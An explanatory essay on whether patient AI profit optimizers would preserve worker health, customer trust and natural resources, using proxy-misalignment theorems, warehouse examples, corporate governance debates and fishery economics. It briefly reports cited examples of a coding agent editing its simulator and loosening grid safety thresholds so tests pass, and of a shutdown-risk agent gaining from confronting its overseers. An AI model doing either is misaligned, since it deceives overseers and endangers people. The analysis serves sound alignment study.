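# Would farsighted AI optimizers preserve worker health, customer trust and natural resources for their own ends?

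## What a measured goal leaves out, and why looking ahead might matter

People who hand a task to someone else, whether an employee, a company or an AI system, usually have to state the goal in terms they can measure, which leaves out other things they care about. Take a warehouse manager whose employer scores her on parcels shipped. She can raise this year's score by speeding up the line. This will injure more workers, but injuries are not part of her score. Next year, though, the warehouse will have more absences and more new hires in training, so it will ship fewer parcels. A manager who thinks only of this year will speed up the line, but one who looks further ahead may leave it alone, even if she does not care about the workers.

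The same reasoning might apply to an AI system told to maximize profit. It could protect workers' health, customers' trust and natural resources purely because it will need them later. Amazon's warehouses give some reason to doubt how far this reasoning holds. The Senate HELP Committee's staff report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), says they recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. An internal Amazon study found that two temporary pandemic policies lowered the risk of injury. One gave workers more time off, and the other paused discipline for those who missed speed requirements. Company leaders declined to keep the policies because productivity might suffer, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations*. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report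 Says* (2024) notes that Amazon rejects the committee's account and says it has made safety a priority. If the staff's account is right, the company knew the policies reduced the risk of injury. It may have judged that injuries would cost it less than a slower pace would, or it may have put little weight on later costs.

### Foresight and patience

The *proxy* is the measurable goal an optimizer pursues in place of everything people want, which in the warehouse case is parcels shipped. Workers' health is an *omitted attribute*, something people care about that the proxy does not count. It is also a *stock*, a quantity that carries over from one period to the next and that a manager can deplete or build up. For example, a back injury from December is still there in January. The *return* on health is the extra parcels that a unit of it yields in later periods. An optimizer *internalizes* health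 when it takes health into account because of that return, not because it values health.

How much the future counts depends on two more quantities. The *horizon* is the last date whose results matter to the optimizer. The *discount rate*, r, is the yearly rate at which the optimizer marks down later results, so a parcel shipped a year from now counts for 1/(1 + r) of a parcel shipped today. *Patience* means a low discount rate. Suppose that speeding up the line gains 1,000 parcels this year and loses 1,200 next year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the loss counts for about 1,143 of today's parcels, which is more than the gain, so the optimizer doesn't speed up the line. At 25 percent, the loss counts for only 960, so it does.

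Patience is different from *foresight*, the ability to predict the later effects of an action. Imagine two managers at identical warehouses. Ana has read the injury studies and can predict the loss of 1,200 parcels almost exactly, but she moves to another employer in December and gives no weight to anything after that. Ben plans to stay for twenty years and gives next year's parcels the same weight as this year's, but he wrongly believes that tired workers recover over the weekend. Both speed up the line. A better forecast would change Ben's decision, but Ana already has an accurate one and would need a longer contract to decide differently.

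The difference matters for AI because more capable systems plausibly predict better, but how much weight a system gives to later results depends on its goal and training. An AI that predicts very well but gives weight only to results within the next quarter is in Ana's position.

### A model in which the omitted attributes always lose

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), written in 2020 for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave an early mathematical form to the worry that optimizers sacrifice whatever their goals leave out. The paper is purely theoretical. It treats the design of an AI system's goal as a principal-agent problem, economists' term for when one party relies on another whose aims differ.

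A state of the world in their model is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. Human utility U(s) rises strictly with every attribute, and each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. To represent scarcity, the model allows only states where C(s) ≤ 0, and C is a continuous function that, like U, rises strictly with every attribute. Raising any attribute therefore uses up some of the available room. The human cannot list all L attributes, so they give the AI agent a proxy that depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. The agent then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing more about the route it takes.

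They prove in Theorem 1 that if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. For the proof, suppose the process settled with some omitted attribute k above its floor. Lowering k by a small amount ε creates slack in the constraint, because C is strictly increasing. Because C is also continuous, the agent can use that slack to raise some counted attribute j by a small amount δ and still be feasible. The proxy rises with j and does not depend on k, so the new state scores higher, and the old one cannot have been the best available.

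Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching a floor need not be a disaster. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it is. Suppose that, ignoring the floors, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any given level of utility. (Formally, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, full optimization ends at or below that level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the compactness condition fails, so does the guarantee for some incomplete proxy. Roughly, the condition is met when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses.

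Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is their sum. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model caps the sum of the squared attributes at 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If no attribute can go below zero and the system starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), it begins in the best feasible state, with the whole budget used. Maximizing the proxy then means setting diversity and well-being to zero and splitting the budget evenly between the other two, at √50 or about 7.07 each. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

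Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a run that begins with high diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might, and there total utility climbs before it drops. A few states along such a path, all of them using the full budget, have the same shape:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
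| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The last step is the ugliest. It gains about 0.14 on the proxy and wipes out the 2 remaining units of diversity and well-being.

How bad the end point is depends heavily on the floors. A platform that began at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a total of 12, would finish better off at 14.1. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes this objection to Theorem 2 and adds another: the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. The state (5, 5, 5, 5) qualifies, since with diversity at zero the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3,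 less than the starting total of 20. Given Actual Balance, Theorem 1 is enough to show that full optimization leaves people worse off than they were at the start. This seems the better way to state the worry, but the argument then fails if anything prevents the swap.

The original paper proposes two remedies, and neither relies on the agent having its own reason to spare an omitted attribute. In the first, the agent must hold every omitted attribute at its present value. In the second, the human keeps replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current state, while the agent moves slowly and wastes nothing. In an interview for Imbue, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), Hadfield-Menell described proxies used this way as giving "local directions of improvement" rather than defining what one wants in the long run.

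In a report published by NeurIPS, one referee objected to the first remedy. If the environment contains a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy, an agent that must hold the height constant will have to keep cutting the tree back. The objection also applies to the model itself, in which nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In the real world, trees grow, fish breed and strained workers recover or get worse without the agent doing anything.

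### No feedback from today's state to tomorrow's output

The model assumes that C rises strictly in each attribute, so cutting one attribute always frees room for another, and raising one never does. Every attribute therefore competes with every other. Another referee remarked that a lot depends on the strict-increase assumptions, and the remark is fair.

Economic models of employees with several tasks distinguish between substitutes and complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026), which places the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model in the same principal-agent family, explains that two tasks are substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost. Health and output look like complements, since a rested crew packs the next parcel more easily. But that alone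 would not exempt health from Theorem 1. As long as keeping workers healthy uses more resources than it saves, an optimizer can cut their health and use the freed resources to increase output. Preventing this would require better health to loosen the constraint itself, so that a warehouse with healthier workers could ship more parcels in total. The Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model excludes this by assumption.

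The exclusion is easy to miss because the model has a variable called time, which tracks how far the optimization has gone. The state at time t is the starting state plus all the changes so far. The agent aims for the highest proxy value it can eventually reach, without adding up the proxy value it earns on the way. C is the same function at every t, so running down community well-being early does not reduce the ad revenue available later. A discount rate would therefore change nothing, and a patient agent would finish with the same omitted attributes at the same minimum values as an impatient one.

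One could try to include time by letting each "state" stand for a whole history, with this year's health, this year's parcels, next year's health and next year's parcels as separate attributes. The proxy would count parcels in both years. But more health this year can make more parcels feasible next year, so C no longer rises strictly with this year's health, and the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't work for that attribute. The swap still works for health in the final year, because no later parcels depend on it, so the optimizer reduces it to its minimum.

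*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a later and more general result, in which an outcome can be a whole trajectory of observations spanning years. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy produces catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour in the same setting is safe, because great damage takes skill. However, the main theorem assumes that the value people place on one outcome is independent of the value they place on any other, and an extension assumes the same for clusters of similar outcomes. These assumptions leave out regularities such as a tendency for workers to be healthy in histories with thirty years of high profit.

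In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its proxy depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator to keep the tests passing. These changes risk a catastrophic blackout. But a blackout is also an outage, so an agent that minimized outages over many years would have some reason to avoid one, though perhaps not much if the collapse of the whole grid counts as a single event.

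In the warehouse, too, the swap has a later effect that Theorem 1 leaves out. Lowering workers' health by ε makes room for δ more parcels this year but reduces the number next year. Whether an optimizer would still make the trade depends on the size of that later loss, whether it can predict the loss and will bear it, and how much weight it gives next year's output.

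## The five conditions for preserving an attribute that is not measured

Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse for a contractor, which ships parcels there on behalf of a retailer. The system's proxy is the contractor's profit. It has to decide whether to refit the packing aisles with lifting equipment, which would cost $10 million and spare the workers' backs. If it skips the refit, it keeps the $10 million, but strained workers will pack fewer parcels, and from next year the contractor will lose $1 million a year forever. (These are made-up figures, and "forever" keeps the arithmetic simple.)

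The proxy does not count workers' health. The system will still pay for the refit if five conditions hold:

1. Health has a return, so that healthier workers bring in more profit in later years.
2. The system is patient enough, and its horizon long enough, for the later profit to outweigh the $10 million.
3. The contractor captures enough of the return, instead of paying for a benefit that goes to others.
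4. The system knows that workers' health affects later profit.
5. No cheaper route gives the same return.

All five conditions must hold if an optimizer preserves an attribute only to serve its proxy and is not mistaken in doing so. If any condition fails, the optimizer might still preserve the attribute because a law protects it, or by mistake.

### Where a return breaks the swap

A two-year version of the warehouse example shows how large a return must be to prevent the swap behind Theorem 1. Let h be the resources used for workers' health this year, y₁ this year's parcels and y₂ next year's. Health and parcels compete for this year's resources, so h + y₁ ≤ 100. Next year's output depends on health, so y₂ ≤ 50 + Rh, where R is the return on each unit of health. The proxy is y₁ + y₂/(1 + r).

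Now lower h by a small amount ε. This year's parcels can rise by ε, just as in the proof. But if the warehouse was going to run at full capacity next year, next year's parcels must fall by Rε. The proxy changes by

ε − Rε/(1 + r) = ε × (1 − R/(1 + r)).

The proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell requires this change to be positive. If R is greater than 1 + r, the change is negative, and the optimizer does better by reversing the swap. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the optimizer therefore preserves health only if each unit yields more than 1.05 parcels next year. If R is 0.8, health still falls to its floor, even though it yields a return.

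If R is zero, the change is ε, whatever the discount rate. Theorem 1 therefore still holds for attributes without a return, such as the back pain a worker feels after retiring.

A return also doesn't correct a proxy that scores some outcomes wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which even a proxy that depends on every attribute can be catastrophic. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about three of the four possible settings but values the fourth most, which makes two trains collide, so foresight would only help it cause the crash.

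### What the later loss is worth today

At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing $1 million a year forever, starting next year, is equivalent to losing $20 million now, because $20 million in a bank at 5 percent pays $1 million a year. This is more than the $10 million saved by neglect, so the system pays for the refit. At 15 percent, the same loss is equivalent to only $1 million/0.15, or about $6.7 million, so the system skips the refit. The break-even rate is 10 percent.

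A short horizon can have the same effect as a high discount rate. At a 5 percent discount rate, a system that counts only the next ten years values the loss at $7.7 million and neglects health. It would need a horizon of at least fifteen years to preserve health. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) examines a related mismatch, in which an agent optimizes over a shorter horizon than its principal cares about, either because someone programmed it that way or because it lacks the computing power to look further. In one example, an agent that has to survive on a limited budget stops choosing a risky action only once its horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

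The relationship that produces the return may also end. Say there is a 10 percent chance each year that the retailer gives the contract to someone else, after which the contractor gains nothing from healthy workers. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives the formula for this kind of risk and applies it to an AI system that people might shut down. If γ is the discount factor for one step and p is the chance that everything ends at that step, the effective discount factor is γ(1 − p). For the warehouse this is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.857, the same as a discount rate of nearly 17 percent with no risk. The loss is then worth $6.0 million, so the system neglects health.

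More patience would not change that decision. Even at a discount rate of zero, the contractor can expect only nine more years of benefit, worth $9 million, which is still less than $10 million. A more secure contract would help. At a 5 percent discount rate, removing the risk would raise the value of the refit's return from $6 million to $20 million, so a patient contractor has a strong reason to look for ways to remove it. Getting a longer contract would be a harmless way. In the shutdown case, the same reasoning can favour confronting the people who can shut the agent down, and an agent that discounts the future little has more to gain from doing so.

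Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents respond to how much later rewards count. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents gossip about each other's behaviour while playing a donation game, in which one player gives up some of its own reward to benefit another. A good reputation is therefore a stock that can bring in donations later. The experiment used discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. At 0.1, a reward in the next round counts for only a tenth as much as the same reward now. Most of the models cooperated more at higher discount factors, and the effect was clearest in models built for reasoning. However, because the experimenters chose the discount factors, the result is evidence only that such agents can act on a discount factor they are given. It doesn't show how patient they would be in a warehouse where nobody had specified one.

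### Sharing the return

Now suppose the contract is secure but passes 60 percent of any productivity gain to the retailer. The contractor pays the full $10 million for the refit but keeps only 40 percent of the return, which is worth $8 million at 5 percent. So it skips the refit, even though the return would have been worth $20 million to the two companies together.

This problem is easier to fix than an insecure contract. If the retailer contributed $3 million, the contractor would pay $7 million for a return worth $8 million to it, and the retailer would get a benefit worth $12 million for its $3 million. A lower discount rate would also help, because below 4 percent the contractor's 40 percent share is worth more than the whole cost. But a deal like this is possible only if the others who benefit are few enough to negotiate with and have money to contribute. If the benefit went to thousands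 of future employers of the same workers, probably nobody would arrange it.

The conditions can also fail jointly when none of them fails alone. At a discount rate of 8 percent with full capture, the return is worth $12.5 million and the system preserves health. At 5 percent with 70 percent capture it is worth $14 million, and the system preserves health again. With a rate of 8 percent *and* 70 percent capture it is worth $8.75 million, and the workers don't get their equipment. In general, if c is the share captured and T the horizon in years, a yearly return of R is worth

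c × R × the sum of ((1 − p)/(1 + r))ᵗ for t = 1, 2, …, T.

Someone who checks each condition separately and finds each one "mostly met" can still reach the wrong answer, because c multiplies everything else and p and r act together in every year.

### Knowing about the return, and cheaper ways to get it

Suppose next that the system is patient and captures everything, but assigns a 40 percent chance that back injuries reduce output at all. The expected loss is then 40 percent of $20 million, or $8 million, so the system skips the refit.

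The patient system could investigate first. If it learned for certain whether the link is real, it would buy the refit in the 40 percent of cases where it is, and in each of those it would be $10 million better off than if it had neglected health. The investigation is therefore worth up to $4 million to it. At a discount rate of 15 percent, however, the discounted loss is smaller than the price of the refit even if the link is certain. A system with that rate would neglect health whatever it learned, so the investigation is worth nothing to it. An impatient optimizer may therefore stay ignorant of a return that it could easily have discovered. Ignorance sometimes preserves an attribute too, because a system that wrongly believed in a return would pay for the refit until it learned better.

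A designer who doubts that the system will discover the link could instead add health to the proxy directly, but this has its own risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can pass through an instrumental state, useful only as a step towards a goal worth a large reward M. If the proxy gives a reward of even M/20 for being in the instrumental state, the agent's best policy can be to stay there and never pursue the goal, because reaching the goal commits it to a very long spell in an ordinary state. People want workers' health for itself as well as for its effect on output, so adding it to the proxy would not be the same mistake. The weight would still matter, because profit already includes the return on health and the designer could easily count that return twice.

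Even an optimizer that meets every other condition may have a cheaper option than preserving the attribute. For example, a $6 million sorting machine might make up exactly the output lost to injuries while the workers go on lifting by hand. With a healthy crew the machine would be useless, because the loading docks could not take any more parcels. The refit and the machine would each prevent a loss worth $20 million, so the system buys the machine, which is cheaper. It makes the same choice at a discount rate of 15 percent, where the loss is worth $6.7 million, and at a rate of zero. A patient optimizer has a reason to maintain its output, but it will protect health only if that is the cheapest way to maintain it.

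The result would be different if the machine cost $600,000 a year to run instead of $6 million once. At a 5 percent discount rate, the present value of those running costs is $12 million, so the refit is cheaper. At 8 percent it is $7.5 million, so the machine is cheaper. How much patience helps therefore depends partly on when the alternative has to be paid for.

### How much of the attribute survives

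So far the refit has been all or nothing, but most decisions about health are easier to divide. Say the warehouse has ten packing aisles, each costing $1 million to refit. Refitting the first, which handles the heaviest parcels, would prevent a loss of $190,000 a year. Refitting the second would prevent a loss of $170,000 a year, and the amount falls by $20,000 with each aisle, to $10,000 for the tenth. The totals are the same as before: the full refit costs $10 million and prevents losses of $1 million a year.

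Refitting the first aisle returns 19 percent a year, the second 17 percent, the third 15 percent, and so on down to 1 percent for the last. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the system refits eight aisles, because the eighth returns exactly 5 percent and breaks even, while the ninth returns only 3 percent. The rule is to invest until the last unit's return equals the discount rate. In the two-year model, the same rule was R = 1 + r, because a unit of health lasted only one year and had to return its own cost as well as the discount rate. The lifting equipment lasts forever, so it has to return only the discount rate.

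| Case | Value of losing $1 million a year | If all or nothing | Aisles refitted out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% discount rate | $20 million | Preserve | 8 |
| 15% discount rate | $6.7 million | Neglect | 3 |
| 5%, ten-year horizon | $7.7 million | Neglect | 4 |
| 5%, 10% yearly chance of losing the contract | $6.0 million | Neglect | 2 |
| 5%, 40% capture | $8.0 million | Neglect | 4 |
| No return, any discount rate | $0 | Neglect | 0 |

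The all-or-nothing example exaggerated how little impatient optimizers protect and how much patient ones do. Impatient optimizers still protect the workers whose injuries cost the most, and the patient one leaves two aisles unchanged. An attribute gets no protection at all only when protecting it brings the optimizer no return.

The rule can also raise or lower an attribute, depending on where it starts. A system that takes over a warehouse with no lifting equipment will install it in eight aisles, leaving workers better off than before. If the warehouse is already fully equipped, the system will remove the equipment from two aisles, provided it can resell it for what it cost. In the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, by contrast, an omitted attribute could never end above its starting level.

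### The profitable level and the level people want

The workers in aisles nine and ten might fairly object that the optimizer does not "preserve" their health. Suppose the lifting in each aisle causes pain that the workers there would together pay $80,000 a year to avoid, and that this pain does not reduce output. Refitting the last two aisles costs $2 million and raises profit by $40,000 a year, which is worth $0.8 million at a 5 percent discount rate, so skipping them leaves the contractor $1.2 million better off. The workers lose $160,000 a year, worth $3.2 million at the same rate. Someone who counted the workers' pain as well as the profit would refit all ten aisles.

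The system has met all five conditions and made no error. It stopped when the return no longer covered the cost, and the return includes only the part of health's value that adds to profit. At a discount rate of 15 percent, it would have stopped after three aisles and left seven crews in pain.

A lower discount rate would narrow this gap. At 1 percent, the system would refit every aisle, because even the tenth has a small return. But workers might also want a slower line in the last hour of a shift, and slowing it might lose more parcels each year than the extra rest ever brings back. In that case, the system would not slow the line at any discount rate. How close the profitable level comes to the desired one therefore depends on how much of what people value feeds back into the proxy, which can differ between attributes in the same warehouse.

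### The same argument about companies

Economists and lawyers have long debated this reasoning with companies as the optimizers and shareholder value as the proxy. Jensen (2001) set out an influential version of the optimistic view in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*. He argued that a company needs a single objective, because maximizing in more than one dimension is logically impossible, and that this objective should be the company's long-run market value. Under his "enlightened value maximization", managers look after employees, customers and other groups because long-run value depends on them, and settle conflicts between these groups by choosing what most increases that value.

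Jensen argued that two centuries of work in economics imply that social welfare is highest when every firm maximizes its total market value, provided there are no externalities and no monopoly. An externality is a failure of capture, because the cost or benefit falls on outsiders. Monopoly weakens the return on treating customers well, because customers who have nowhere else to go will keep buying even if the company treats them badly.

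*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) criticizes a closely related doctrine, "enlightened shareholder value". Britain's Companies Act of 2006 adopted a form of it, which requires directors to consider employees, the community and the environment as a means to the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita accept that treating employees well can help a company attract, keep and motivate them. But they argue that the word "enlightened" adds nothing to the goal, because ordinary shareholder value already calls for everything of this kind that is profitable. Even Milton Friedman, the best-known opponent of corporate social responsibility, observed that spending on a local community might make it easier to attract good employees.

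Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2022), in *Does Enlightened Shareholder Value Add Value?*, argue that telling corporate leaders to consider stakeholders while maximizing shareholder value is equivalent to telling them just to maximize it. If they are right, telling an AI system to maximize profit "while considering workers" would make no difference if the system was already patient and well informed. Two of their assumptions, that leaders are not myopic and that they know the consequences of their choices, closely match the conditions on patience and knowledge. They see no evidence that leaders who generally understand profitable strategy are especially likely to overlook stakeholders. That seems reasonable for executives, who can walk through the warehouse. It is less obviously true of an AI system whose data cover every parcel but very few injuries, so a reminder about workers might be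 useful there.

The more important part of Bebchuk and Tallarita's reply is that trade-offs remain even after a company has done everything for its stakeholders that also benefits shareholders. They describe a company that already pays enough to attract and keep productive staff and has money left over for dividends. Raising wages further would make employees better off and shareholders worse off. Bebchuk and Tallarita think such trade-offs are everywhere. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, had instead defended its 2019 statement on corporate purpose by saying that the interests of all stakeholders are "inseparable in the long term".

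Bebchuk and colleagues give five hypothetical cases against that claim, and in several they explicitly grant the company a long-term view. In one, an oil company finds that a high-emission project maximizes its long-term profit, even after counting the effects on its own reputation and sustainability. The capture condition fails because most of the climate damage falls on other people. In another, a manufacturer moves its plants to a country with much lower wages, and the long-term savings far exceed any reputational cost. It still needs workers, but it can hire them for less. In a third, a company reduces its taxes by entirely legal means, at the expense of taxpayers from whom it may never need anything in return.

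Supporters of the optimistic view can point to studies in which companies with more satisfied employees earned higher shareholder returns. Bebchuk and Tallarita answer that such results fit their view equally well, because some generosity is profitable for some firms. The warehouse example shows how spending on health can be profitable on average while further spending returns little. Refitting the first eight aisles costs $8 million and prevents losses of $960,000 a year, an average return of 12 percent. A researcher who compared refitted warehouses with neglected ones would find that health is an excellent investment, even though refitting the ninth aisle would return only 3 percent.

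Colin Mayer, an advocate of stakeholder governance, replied to Bebchuk and Tallarita in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism* (2020). He argues that trade-offs are just as common when a board serves only shareholders, and that judging them is a basic function of a board. This is a fair defence of letting directors weigh competing interests. It does not support the idea that long-run profit makes the conflicts disappear, which Mayer and his opponents both seem to reject.

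Some writers on AI have applied the same reasoning, mainly to ask when it would fail. The LessWrong forum post *The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's regard for his own interest rather than his benevolence. It considers a future in which highly capable AI remains a regular part of the economy for some time, and discusses the common reply to pessimists that earlier technologies eventually raised average welfare. Another post, *Alignment is not all you need*, gives a reason that pattern might not continue: once AI generates all the wealth, people have no leverage to ensure good treatment. In the warehouse, once machines packed every parcel, refitting an aisle would prevent no losses, so the system would refit none at any discount rate.

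## Resource stocks: when a patient owner conserves and when extinction pays

The return on a stock of fish is mostly the new fish it adds each year, so it is easier to measure than the output a warehouse will lose next year because of an injury. Economists have therefore worked out the theory of preserving something for profit most exactly for fisheries. They usually start with a single owner, who captures the whole return, whereas fleets sharing a stock would each lose part of it to the others.

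### How large a stock the owner keeps

Suppose the owner can sell any quantity at a constant price and that catching fish costs nothing. Leaving one more tonne in the sea means giving up the price of a tonne today. In exchange, the stock's yearly growth changes slightly, and the owner can catch any extra growth every year without touching the extra tonne. Write F(x) for the yearly growth of a stock of x tonnes. The extra growth is then F′(x), the slope of F at x. An extra catch of F′(x) tonnes a year forever is worth F′(x)/r tonnes today, so leaving the tonne pays as long as F′(x) is greater than r. The owner stops where

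F′(x) = r.

This is the same rule as in the warehouse aisles, except that the growth of the stock replaces the prevented losses. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, derives the same condition and points out that it may have no solution. If growth per extra fish stays below r even as the stock shrinks, the most profitable stock is zero.

The usual way to put numbers on this is logistic growth, F(x) = ρx(1 − x/K). K is the natural level, where the stock settles if nobody fishes, and ρ is the maximum growth rate, which a very small stock with plenty of food and space approaches. Total growth is low in a small stock because there are few parents and low in a nearly full one because of crowding. It peaks at K/2. The slope is F′(x) = ρ(1 − 2x/K), and setting it equal to r gives

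x* = (K/2)(1 − r/ρ).

In this example, a fast-growing species with ρ = 0.5 has a natural level K of 100,000 tonnes. An owner with a discount rate of 5 percent would keep a stock of 0.45K, or 45,000 tonnes, which yields 12,375 tonnes a year. A stock of 50,000 tonnes would yield slightly more, 12,500. The owner still gains by selling the extra 5,000 tonnes once, because the 125 tonnes a year given up are worth only 2,500 tonnes today.

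A slow-growing species with ρ = 0.05 does worse. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the owner keeps 0.30K, or 30,000 tonnes, and catches 1,050 tonnes a year. At 10 percent, the owner keeps nothing. Selling those 30,000 tonnes and investing the money at 10 percent would earn the value of 3,000 tonnes a year, almost three times the value of the annual catch.

Even a perfectly patient owner would not preserve all of an untouched stock. With r = 0 the formula gives a best level of K/2, so the owner removes half the stock, which would only have crowded the rest. The same owner would let a badly overfished stock recover, but only to K/2. Fisher shows that the best level rises if a living stock has value apart from the harvest. Wild wheat is one example. Farmers in the American Northwest can rely on a rust-resistant crop for only about five years before the disease overcomes it, and breeders then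 need wild varieties to restore the resistance. But a private owner would not capture public benefits of this kind, so they would not affect how much it harvests.

An owner can also have a high r without being impatient. Imagine an AI system told to have as much money as possible in fifty years. Its goal doesn't favor early profit as such. But if it can invest at 10 percent, a dollar earned today becomes about $117 by the deadline, while a dollar's worth of fish growing at 5 percent becomes less than $12, so it will sell the fish. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes this as an incentive to "mine" the stock and put the money elsewhere. In *The economics of species extinction*, Fraser, Roberts and Brock quote the economist Swanson, who says a species dies out because people see it as an "inferior asset". Optimizers that are good at finding investments would therefore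 demand a higher return from a natural stock, however farsighted they were.

### Clark's conditions for profitable extinction

Until the early 1970s, fisheries economists mostly blamed overfishing on competition between fishers. An influential study of Pacific halibut had concluded that a sole owner would never push a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, whatever the owner's discount rate. The formula above contradicts this, and the mathematician Colin Clark established the point in two 1973 papers, *The Economics of Overexploitation* in Science and *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* in the Journal of Political Economy. He argued that a company with secure ownership of an animal population might make more money by exterminating it.

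Clark's result needs two conditions. The first is that the price of an animal exceeds the cost of catching it even as the stock dwindles to zero, as Sinn (1982) explains in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*. The second concerns the discount rate. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* quotes the Science paper's statement that maximizing present value leads to extinction whenever the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum reproductive potential.

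The logistic example required a discount rate above ρ for extinction to pay, while Clark's condition requires one above 2ρ because it also counts the savings on hunting when whales are more plentiful. Suppose 1,000 whales are left, the population can grow by 10 percent a year, and the last whale would sell for just enough to cover the cost of catching it. Profit per whale then rises with the number of whales, because they are easier to find. Let it be $10 for each whale in the sea, or $10,000 at present. A company that takes only the growth catches 100 whales a year and earns $1 million. One more whale in the sea would add about $2,000 a year, half from extra births and half from cheaper hunting. Killing that whale now brings in about $10,000, so sparing it returns 20 percent a year, twice the growth rate. If hunting costs did not depend on the number of whales, only the births would count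 and the return would be 10 percent.

Clark used the blue whale as his example. Struben's simulation, which stays close to Clark's assumptions, puts the maximum reproductive rate at about 10 percent, so a discount rate above 20 percent would be enough for extinction. Between 10 and 20 percent, the outcome depends on how fast costs rise. The University of Houston radio essay *Economics of Environment* gives a popular version of the argument, in which a company that killed every blue whale in 1960 would by now earn more in interest than it could by whaling.

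The history of whaling does not test this, because competing fleets hunted whales that no single company owned. By some estimates, they reduced the blue whale population by up to 90 percent. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay asked what a single profit-seeking regulator could have done in the earlier Dutch hunt for the eastern Arctic bowhead, which ended in that population's extinction. They found that policies aimed only at profit could have saved the bowheads and also raised the whalers' incomes. Slow growth alone evidently does not make extinction the more profitable choice.

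### Fish that cost more to catch as they get scarcer

The first of Clark's conditions often fails. Sinn considers species that are scattered over the ocean, where the catch per fisher depends on the number of fish per square mile. As the stock approaches zero, so does the catch per fisher, and the cost of catching each fish rises without limit. Below some stock size, fishing is therefore unprofitable, however slowly the species grows.

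Suppose a day's fishing costs $2,000, fish sell for $1,000 a tonne, and a boat catches 10 tonnes a day from the full stock of 100,000 tonnes. If the catch per day falls in proportion to the stock, the boat breaks even at 20,000 tonnes. Even an owner who cared only about today would stop there. A more patient one would stop earlier, because each extra tonne in the sea makes all later fishing cheaper. Clark and the economist Gordon Munro added this saving to the basic rule, which becomes

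F′(x) + (yearly saving in fishing costs from one more tonne) ÷ (profit on a tonne caught now) = r.

Applied to the earlier cases, the rule gives much larger stocks:

| Growth rate ρ | Discount rate r | Stock kept if fishing is free | Stock kept if a fishing day costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 50,000 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes |
| 0.5 | 5% | 45,000 tonnes | 57,000 tonnes |
| 0.05 | 2% | 30,000 tonnes | 48,000 tonnes |
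| 0.05 | 10% | 0 | 29,000 tonnes |

In the last row, the owner who would have emptied the sea now keeps 29,000 tonnes. In the first two rows, the owner keeps more than the 50,000 tonnes that give the largest sustainable catch. *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* (Olson and Roy, 1996) proves more generally that conservation can be the best policy even when the discount rate exceeds the natural growth rate at every stock size, if the stock affects returns strongly enough.

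Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, argue that conserving fish pays in most real fisheries. They estimated the most profitable stock size for two kinds of tuna in the western and central Pacific, and for Australia's northern tiger prawn and its orange roughy, which is long-lived and slow-growing. At reasonable discount rates and then-current prices and costs, the most profitable stock in all four cases was larger than the stock that gives the biggest sustainable catch. According to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), once the fish reached the target level, catching the same amount or slightly less took 20 to 30 percent less fishing effort. Profits turned negative long before the fish ran out.

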